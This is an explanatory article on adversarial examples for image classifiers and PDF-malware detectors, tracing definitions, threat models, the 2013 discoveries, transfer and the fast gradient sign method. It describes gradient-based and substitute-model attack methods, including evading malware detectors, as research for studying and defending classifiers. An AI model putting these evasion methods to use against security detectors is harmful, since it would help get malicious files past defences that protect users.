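# Adversarial examples: how small perturbations mislead neural networks, and defence as robust optimisation

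## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the effect with a photograph of a pig. A neural network labels the photograph correctly, but after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice, the network labels it an airliner.

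Researchers first reported this behaviour in modern neural networks in 2013, and have since tried to explain it and to train networks that don't have it. The main approach to training comes from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics about choices that must hold up in the worst case. The trainer works out the most damaging change an attacker could make to each image and trains the model on the changed image. Neural networks are still far less robust than human vision, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

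### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, giving the brightness of red, green and blue. Image files usually record each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. An image of 32 × 32 pixels therefore becomes a vector x of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

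Most of the experiments use one of three collections of labelled images. MNIST has greyscale images of handwritten digits, at 28 × 28 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some as specific as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", and networks commonly process them at 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

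A classifier is a function f that takes such a vector and returns one score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. In a neural network, many units arranged in layers compute this function. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result (Petersen and Zech, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, 2025). The weights and constants are the network's parameters, written θ.

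Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. The usual loss converts the scores into probabilities, then takes minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The trainer then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, and repeats this over many images.

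The loss depends on the image as well as on the parameters, so it has a second gradient. Hold θ fixed and ask how the loss would change if the red value of the first pixel went up slightly, then its green value, and so on through the whole image. For CIFAR-10 the answers form a list of 3,072 numbers, the input gradient, and it points in the direction in image space along which the loss rises fastest. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems next to each other. With δ for the change to the image and y for its correct class, they are:

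- Training: choose θ to minimise loss(θ, x, y).
- Attack: keep θ fixed and choose δ to maximise loss(θ, x + δ, y).

An attacker who wants a wrong label tries to increase the loss, because the loss responds to every tiny change to the image. Such a change almost never alters the label, so checking the label alone gives the attacker no hint about what to try next.

### How large a change

Without a limit on δ the attacker's problem is trivial, since one could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The limit takes the form of a norm, a measure of the size of the perturbation δ. Two norms dominate the research:

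- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), where d is the number of values in the image.
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The budget, ε, is the maximum allowed size of a perturbation. The ε-ball around the original input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

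The standard ℓ∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is the setting on the public leaderboard that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced. Every value in an image may change by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest permitted perturbation changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, and its ℓ2 length is 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. A perturbation that changes a single value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 length of only 1, but it exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of about 32. Many tiny changes can add up to a large ℓ2 distance, and much of the theory of adversarial examples depends on that fact.

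RobustBench also has an ℓ2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, this changes each value by a little over two brightness steps, but an attacker may instead concentrate the whole change in one place. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, which is smaller than the ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10. However, each image has 150,528 values, so changing all of them by the full 4/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1.

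In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) argues for ℓ∞ over ℓ2 using distances between MNIST digits. (He leaves out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.) The closest two images from different classes in his comparison, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart in ℓ2. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a digit readable, but its ℓ2 length is 4.8. An ℓ2 limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn the 4 into a real 9. Under ℓ∞ the order is reversed, because the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow limits the argument to visual recognition. For malware, he would want changes to the code that preserve what it does, and a norm doesn't help identify those.

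### The formal definition

Take an image x with correct class y. A perturbation δ produces an adversarial example if

argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y,  ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε  and  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here argmax gives the class k with the highest score, and p is 2 or ∞. The last condition, which *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) states explicitly, keeps every value within the valid range for an image.

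This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong class counts as a success. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also defines a targeted version, in which the classifier must output a class the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, but sometimes they are the only useful kind. Goodfellow gives the example of a door with face recognition, where an intruder has to be identified as someone with access, since being mistaken for another stranger would not open the door.

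The formula assumes that y is still the correct label for the altered image. Petersen and Zech make this assumption part of their definition by positing a ground-truth classifier g, which represents how a person would label any image and has an extra label for images that show nothing relevant. For an altered image to be an adversarial example, g must give it the same label as the original, other than the extra one, and the trained classifier must get the original right and the altered image wrong. Nobody can compute g, so in practice researchers choose a perturbation budget small enough that they trust the class not to change, and keep the original label. For example, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an altered image as misclassified if the output differs from the label people gave the clean one.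 Researchers disagree about whether a small norm guarantees that the class stays the same.

### What the attacker may do and know

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies the attacks the model should withstand. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask that it cover the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's capabilities have to be restricted, because no defence would survive an attacker who could rewrite the network's weights. People who test a defence must also stay within its threat model if they want to refute its claims. If the designers claim robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack that exceeds this ℓ2 limit is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

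Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker can't do this, but may be able to submit images and see the predicted labels or probabilities, or may build a separate model and hope that perturbations made for it also work on the target. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" inconsistently, so it helps to check what access each paper gives the attacker.

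Most benchmarks assume a white-box attacker, even though real attackers often know much less. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. The defender may still keep a secret if, like an encryption key, it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each prediction meet these conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse is not always true.

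The white-box setting also assumes that the defender commits to a model first and the attacker then designs perturbations for it. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could collect the altered images and train on them, and Goodfellow notes that the defender usually wins in that case. He thinks the problem remains unsolved mainly because the defender has to commit first.

### Clean and robust accuracy

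Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under every perturbation in the ε-ball. Lecture notes from Stanford, *Adversarial Learning*, put the two side by side as probabilities over test images. In the notation used above:

- Clean accuracy: Pr[the prediction for x is y].
- Robust accuracy: Pr[the prediction for x + δ is y for every δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε].

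The zero perturbation also lies in the ball, so an image that the model already gets wrong counts as an error in both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it can be far lower. Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network that had a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because the network must classify every image in the ball correctly. If altered images must use whole brightness steps, a budget of 8/255 gives each value up to 17 possible settings, so the ball around one CIFAR-10 image contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with about 3,780 digits. There are better methods than checking them one by one, but Croce and colleagues point out that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which in practice means that no known method stays fast as networks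 grow. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, although an attacker who follows the gradient may find one directly.

Researchers estimate robust accuracy by running attacks and counting the images that are still classified correctly. If an attack finds a perturbation that changes the label, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on the altered image. If it finds nothing, either no such perturbation exists or the search missed it, and the count treats the image as robust in both cases. The measured figure is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and adding another attack can lower this figure but not raise it. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed, the top model scored 66.58%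 under the standard set of attacks and 66.56% once the results of a further attack were included, a difference of two images in 10,000. With weaker attacks, the measured figure can be far too high. A lower bound requires a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction on a given image.

Robust accuracy counts a successful perturbation just inside the budget ε as a failure but ignores one just outside it. Some papers instead report the average size of the smallest successful perturbation, which needs no fixed ε. Others use the average worst-case loss, the highest loss an attacker can reach within the ball around each image, averaged over images. Unlike a count of errors, loss varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so a trainer can try to reduce the average worst-case loss.

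### Does the change have to be invisible?

Imperceptibility is a convention of this line of research, and some researchers define adversarial examples without it. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, now prefers a definition that covers any input an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". His photograph of an apple in a mesh bag meets this definition because he was looking for a context strange enough to fool a good vision model. The only tag the model returned was "material". Elsayed and colleagues also don't require imperceptibility, because that would rule out adversarial examples for people by definition, and they wanted to test by experiment whether such examples exist.

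Security is another reason for the wider definition. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) arrange attackers along a scale, from those who must make undetectable changes to those who can submit any input. For example, someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automated copyright filter. Cropping the picture may be enough, and viewers don't mind that the cropping is obvious.

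According to Goodfellow, researchers use norm balls because they want to test a classifier on images outside the dataset, and paying people to label each one is slow and expensive. An image close to a labelled one can be given the same label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, and it does not matter whether a person could spot the change. He calls this setup a "toy game", good for basic research but irrelevant to most practical security. Carlini and colleagues accept that the setting is narrow, but argue that a model which fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. However, a high score at ε = 8/255 is no evidence that a model can cope with a cropped video or an apple in a bag.

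## The discovery, 2013

In 2013 two research groups, working separately, used gradients to find small changes to an input that make a neural network give the wrong answer. One group, mostly at the University of Cagliari in Italy, wanted to know how easily an attacker could get malware past a detector. The other, mostly at Google and New York University, was trying to understand what deep image networks learn.

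### Getting malware past a detector

Spammers had been evading filters for years. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field by two of the Cagliari researchers, dates the first academic work on the subject to 2004. The filters in that work were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and added up the weights of the words in a message. A spammer could get through by misspelling the words that most suggested spam or by adding words typical of ordinary mail.

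Nonlinear classifiers looked safer than linear ones. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the files past it, which they credited to the detector's nonlinearity. Biggio and Roli think the attack did poorly because it was suited to linear classifiers. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote with Biggio, Corona and colleagues, presented an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers.

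The detector computes a score g(x), which is positive for files it considers malicious and negative for files it considers legitimate. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker tries to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. At each step the attacker computes the gradient of g, moves a short way in the opposite direction, and returns to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far. The attack continues even after the score turns negative, because a defender could catch a file that only just passes by moving the threshold slightly. Projected gradient descent, now a standard attack on image classifiers, works in the same way, and Biggio and Roli say that later researchers reinvented it independently.

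The detectors in the experiment represented each PDF as a list of about 100 keyword counts. The attacker could raise these counts but not lower them, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but deleting one tends to corrupt the file. The distance d was the number of keywords added, capped at 50. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a later chapter by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), justifies such a limit on the grounds that bigger files take longer to transmit and so infect fewer machines.

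The experiment used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files and a threshold that raised false alarms on 0.5% of the legitimate ones. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the most influential keyword, usually "/Linearized". A nonlinear support vector machine took more changes to evade.

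Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the keywords and the type of classifier but not its parameters or training data. This attacker collected 100 files, had the detector label them, trained a substitute classifier on those labels and attacked the substitute. The resulting files evaded the real detector only slightly less often than files designed with full knowledge of it.

Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade. Far from the boundary between the classes, their score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a second term to the objective that rewarded files for resembling known legitimate ones. This gave the search a direction to follow, and far more files evaded the networks. Such files had existed all along, but the gradient alone had not led the search to them. Researchers later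 found the same problem, which they called gradient masking, in many proposed defences.

The group also tried the attack on handwritten digits, altering an image of a 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. The altered image looked little like a 7 without the resemblance term, but became a blend of the two digits when the term was included. A person might be unsure which digit the blend shows, so it may not count as an adversarial example if the true class has to stay the same.

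### Searching for the smallest change

The other group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, appeared in December 2013. The group looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's prediction. Biggio and Roli recount that the group expected changes to the background or the object's shape, which would have revealed what the network relied on. The changes were almost invisible.

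For an image x and a chosen wrong label l, the problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,

where f now stands for the predicted label. Biggio's group fixed the size of the change and pushed the score as far as possible. Szegedy's group fixed the label and made the change as small as possible. The smallest change shows how sensitive a network is, but Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should assume an attacker who uses the whole budget.

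Because the label alone can't guide the search, Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, l) subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability. A large c keeps the change small but may leave the old label in place, and a small c produces the wrong label at the cost of a larger change. The attacker therefore wants the largest c that still works. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain, one solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c and narrows the range each time. (Szegedy and colleagues write of finding the minimum c, which would make sense if c multiplied the loss instead.)

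Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, apply the weight to the loss and describe how they search for its value. They start with a tiny weight and double it until the attack succeeds. They then repeatedly try the midpoint between the highest weight known to fail and the lowest known to succeed, until the two are nearly equal.

The optimiser for each value of the weight is L-BFGS. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as keeping a history of gradients and positions from earlier steps, which it uses to choose better steps than the current gradient alone would give. A box-constrained version keeps every pixel value in its valid range. Such methods need a lot of computing resources to train a network with hundreds of millions of weights, but here the only unknowns are the pixel changes. Tabacof and Valle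 had 784 of them for MNIST and 146,523 for their ImageNet network.

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the penalty method only approximates the smallest change, and a smaller one may exist. If the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with no local minimum above the lowest point, the method would find the exact minimum.

### How small the changes were

Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel value, √(Σδᵢ²/d). On AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. Their illustration shows randomly selected images, and AlexNet classified the altered version of each as an ostrich. Similarly slight changes also stopped a car detector from recognising cars. The detector was built on top of a network with about a billion parameters, trained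 without labels on images from YouTube.

On MNIST the changes were larger. Two small networks with sigmoid units, which squash their output into a fixed range, misclassified about 1.6% of ordinary test digits. Average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 brought their accuracy on the training images to 0%. Over 784 pixels, these distortions correspond to ℓ2 lengths of about 1.6 and 1.8. In Goodfellow's comparison, the closest two digits of different classes were 2.83 apart.

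Random noise had a much weaker effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, well above the size of those perturbations, caused no errors in either sigmoid network. With a standard deviation of 1, the digits were barely readable, yet the classifier still identified 51% of them correctly. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters far more than its size, which is why ordinary tests with noisy images had not exposed the problem.

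### Transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues then took images altered to mislead one network and gave them to other networks. They expected the exact perturbation to depend on chance details of training, but some of the images misled the other networks too.

The rates varied widely. Perturbations made for the smaller sigmoid network, with 100 units in each of its two hidden layers, caused 6.6% errors in the larger one, with 200 units in each. Perturbations made for the larger network caused 20.3% errors in the smaller. Both networks classified all the unaltered training images correctly, so the perturbations account for all these errors. The rate reached 87.1% between two linear classifiers.

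Some of the other entries are less impressive than they look. Perturbations made for the smaller sigmoid network produced 21.1% errors in a heavily regularised linear classifier (one trained with a strong penalty on large weights), but that classifier already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong. Perturbations made for the linear classifier produced 48.1% errors in the sigmoid network, but they were more than twice as large, with an average distortion of 0.14.

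In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether transfer depends on shared training images. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images in half, then trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same architecture, and B had larger hidden layers. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images.

| Perturbations made for | Tested on | Errors at original size (about 0.06) | Errors when enlarged to 0.1 |
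|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |
| None (random noise) | A, B and C | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

At their original size, perturbations made for a network trained on one half of the data caused error rates of only 5.1% to 8.2% in networks trained on the other half. Enlarged to 0.1, they caused error rates of 22% to 50%, while random noise of the same size barely raised errors above the usual 2%. Enlarging them probably helped because the smallest successful perturbation moves an image only just across the first network's decision boundary. A second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the image correctly until the perturbation moves it further in the same direction.

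Black-box attacks through a substitute model rely on transfer. Biggio and Roli claim that the substitute detectors in their 2013 paper were the first demonstration of transfer, although the attacker in that paper knew what type of classifier to train. Who first discovered adversarial examples as a whole also depends on how the term is defined. *Back in Black* (2021) dates their discovery in deep image networks to 2013, but notes that other researchers trace the field back to spam filters.

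Szegedy and colleagues did not explain why transfer happens. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) summarises a later proposal by Tramèr and colleagues, who estimated that adversarial examples fill a connected space of about 25 dimensions, large enough for the spaces of different classifiers to overlap. Other researchers have since proposed that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns.

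### One perturbation for most images

The 2013 attack computed a new perturbation for every image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single perturbations that change a network's prediction on most images. They start with a perturbation v = 0 and go through a set of images one at a time. If adding v already changes an image's label, they move on. Otherwise they find the smallest extra change that makes the label change, add it to v, and shrink the result back to the permitted size. They repeat this until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the set.

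Using 10,000 training images, they computed a perturbation for each of six ImageNet networks and tested it on 50,000 images that had played no part in the computation. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 of the 255 steps, more than twice today's usual ImageNet budget. The perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels. For one network, a perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30%. (These figures count changed labels, including those of images the network had already got wrong.)

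The perturbations also transferred between networks. The perturbation for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of the other five networks, and the lowest rate for any pair was 39.2%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained this by the shape of the boundaries between classes. For each image, they found the direction of the shortest route across the nearest boundary. Many of these directions lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole image space. If the directions had been unrelated, no single perturbation could have done much better than random noise. At the same ℓ2 length, a random perturbation changed 10% of labels, one drawn at random from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed nearly 38%, and the universal perturbation changed 85%.

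Training one network further on images with universal perturbations helped only a little. A newly computed perturbation still changed its labels for 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%, and repeating the procedure brought no further improvement. *Multi-attacks* (2023) extended the idea to single perturbations that make a network misclassify more than 100 images, each as a wrong class chosen for that image.

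### How far a network can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also asked how much a small change at the input could grow on its way through the layers. A function φ has Lipschitz constant L if, for every x and δ,

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest L for which the output never moves more than L times as far as the input. Many layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix W, add a fixed vector and set negative values to zero. Adding a fixed vector doesn't change the distance between two points, and setting negative values to zero can't increase it. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore at most ‖W‖, the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. Since each layer takes the output of the one before, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on that of the whole network.

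For AlexNet's eight layers with weights, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Their product is about 793,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. A bound this large allows tiny perturbations to have huge effects, but it doesn't prove that any do. To reach it, the change leaving each layer would have to point in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and there may be no input for which this happens at every layer.

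*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) gives a small example of how multiplying layer bounds can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. A network can compute |x| by adding the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The output never changes faster than the input, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the layer bounds is 2. The product is too large because it treats both units as active at once, when only one ever is. For functions that rise and fall many times, the overestimate can grow without limit.

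A small bound, by contrast, guarantees that no perturbation of size ε can change the label if the correct class leads every other class by more than the bound allows such a perturbation to change the scores. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested penalising large layer bounds during training. When Huster and colleagues tried this on MNIST, they could rule out larger perturbations, but only up to a point, and stronger penalties reduced accuracy on unaltered digits.

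### Blind spots and pockets

Szegedy and colleagues concluded that deep networks have "intrinsic blind spots" related to the data in a non-obvious way. Researchers had assumed that a network which classifies an image correctly will also correctly classify any nearly identical image, but the experiments showed otherwise. The same adversarial examples often fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, which suggested that the errors were not quirks of one network or training set.

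"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also tried to explain how a network could do so well on test images when almost all of them had adversarial examples very close by. It suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" of very low probability, which random sampling hardly ever hits. It compared them to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line, although a number picked at random is almost certain to be irrational.

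The comparison cannot be literally true for these networks. A finite Lipschitz bound guarantees that their scores vary continuously with the input, so if a wrong class scores highest at one point, it also does so at every point close enough to it. Each clear misclassification is therefore surrounded by a region of misclassified images, however small. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) rejected the idea that adversarial examples lie in pockets, though Goodfellow and Szegedy had both worked on the 2013 paper. They found that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions.

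Tabacof and Valle tested the same question by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. The noise had to be considerably stronger than the original perturbation before all of the images lost their wrong label. This suggests that adversarial images are not isolated points, since a little noise should then have been enough to change their labels. The unaltered images kept their correct labels under still more noise, so the adversarial regions are less stable than the ordinary ones.

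Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples, replacing old ones with new ones as the network changed. A small MNIST network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% using dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. These error rates are for ordinary test digits and don't measure resistance to attack. The error rate improved only when the researchers perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images.

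The 2013 results were hard to reconcile with any explanation based on the complexity of deep networks. An average distortion of only 0.062 reduced a linear classifier with no hidden layers to 0% accuracy, about the same distortion as the two sigmoid networks required. Goodfellow and colleagues took up this point in 2014, arguing that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

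## The linear explanation, from 2014

In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier will have adversarial examples if it has many inputs and its score responds to them roughly linearly. They used this argument to derive a much faster attack than the one from 2013. In 2016 other researchers objected that linear classifiers are not always vulnerable. Since 2020, mathematicians have proved versions of the argument for neural networks with random weights.

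### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a linear score, w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where n is the number of inputs. A perturbation δ changes this score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker raises the score the most by choosing δᵢ = ε wherever the weight wᵢ is positive and δᵢ = −ε wherever it is negative. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

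w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε·m·n,

where m is the mean absolute weight. The shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single value changes by more than ε.

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072 and the usual ε is 8/255. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, changing one value by ε moves the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all of them, with signs that match the weights, moves it by about 0.96. If the signs of δ are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε·m·√n, or about 0.017. Both perturbations have the same ℓ∞ size and the same ℓ2 length, yet the aligned one has √3072 ≈ 55 times the effect. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that random noise does little harm.

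A shift of 0.96 towards zero changes the label if the unaltered image's score is less than 0.96 from zero. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, and the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is typically about 0.32 above or below zero, so the aligned perturbation is easily large enough.

Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because a faint signal that matches the weights can affect the output more than much stronger signals that don't. They also point out that a classifier should ignore changes in brightness too small for an ordinary image file to record, but a linear classifier with enough inputs can't ignore them.

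Deep networks are not linear, but their designers favour nearly linear parts because these make training easier. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Sigmoid units flatten out at both ends of their range, but people who train them try to keep them in the middle, where the curve is almost straight. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks too.

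### The fast gradient sign method

The attack replaces the loss with a linear approximation around the original image. With g for the input gradient,

loss(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ loss(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

Only the last term depends on δ, and it has the same form as w·δ above, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within the budget is therefore

δ = ε·sign(g),

which raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full ε, however small its gradient is. (Under an ℓ2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, so values with larger gradients change more.)

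FGSM needs only one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 attack solves an optimisation problem repeatedly for each image. For a linear classifier with two classes, the approximation is exact, so FGSM finds the worst perturbation in the ε-ball. For a deep network, it finds the worst one only if the loss stays close to linear over the whole distance, so its success rate is some evidence of how linear networks are.

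The best-known example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave it with a perturbation of ε = 0.007, about one brightness step on GoogLeNet's input scale. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional network an error rate of 87.15%, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels. That ε isn't comparable with today's 8/255, because the researchers had rescaled the images first.

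For MNIST they used ε = 0.25. They considered such large changes fair because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits. Their tests included maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums.

| Classifier on MNIST, ε = 0.25 | Error on FGSM images | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear, no hidden layers) | 99.9% | 79.3% |
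| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks combined | 91.1% | not given |
| Maxout network trained with random noise of ±ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network trained on FGSM images | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Radial basis function network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Combining twelve networks gave little protection, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks. Training with random noise hardly helped either. Random noise has, on average, no component along any particular direction, so it rarely produces the perturbations that mislead the network.

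Training on FGSM images worked much better. It minimised the average of two losses, one on the ordinary image and one on an FGSM version recomputed for the current network. Error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network trained this way had an error rate of 0.78% on ordinary digits, compared with 1.14%. But the 17.9% applies only to one-step attacks, and later researchers found that attacks with several steps still defeat such networks.

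The radial basis function network is the least linear model in the table. Its units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It still misclassified more than half of the FGSM images, but with almost no confidence, whereas its average confidence on ordinary digits was 60.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted the attack did badly even on its training images. They suspected a trade-off between ease of training and resistance to attack.

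### Why the same images fool different networks

The linear account could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If the loss is roughly linear, any large enough perturbation that points broadly the same way as the gradient will work, so it doesn't have to match any one network's gradient exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by adding larger and larger multiples of the FGSM perturbation to an image of a digit. The scores for the ten classes changed along nearly straight lines, with a few bends, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes.

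Different networks also tend to give an adversarial image the same wrong label. The proposed reason is that they all resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same data, and that this classifier changes little from one sample of the data to another. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues gave images made for a maxout network to two other models, softmax regression and a less linear radial basis function network. They compared each model with the maxout network on the images that both got wrong. Softmax regression chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, and the radial basis function network did so 54.3% of the time. With nine wrong digits to choose from, 54.3% is still far above chance, so the less linear model shared many of the errors too. The researchers say that linearity accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it.

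### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the argument accounts only for the shift in the score. The score itself, w·x, can also grow in proportion to n, in which case the attacker needs the same change per pixel however many pixels there are.

They tested this with linear support vector machines that told 3s from 7s, using MNIST digits at the original 28 × 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 × 200, which gave 51 times as many inputs. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Divided by the square root of the number of pixels, these are nearly the same, at 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel. The test shows that a large n is not enough by itself, but it doesn't settle what happens with photographs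 of genuinely higher resolution, because the enlarged digits contain no new detail apart from some added noise.

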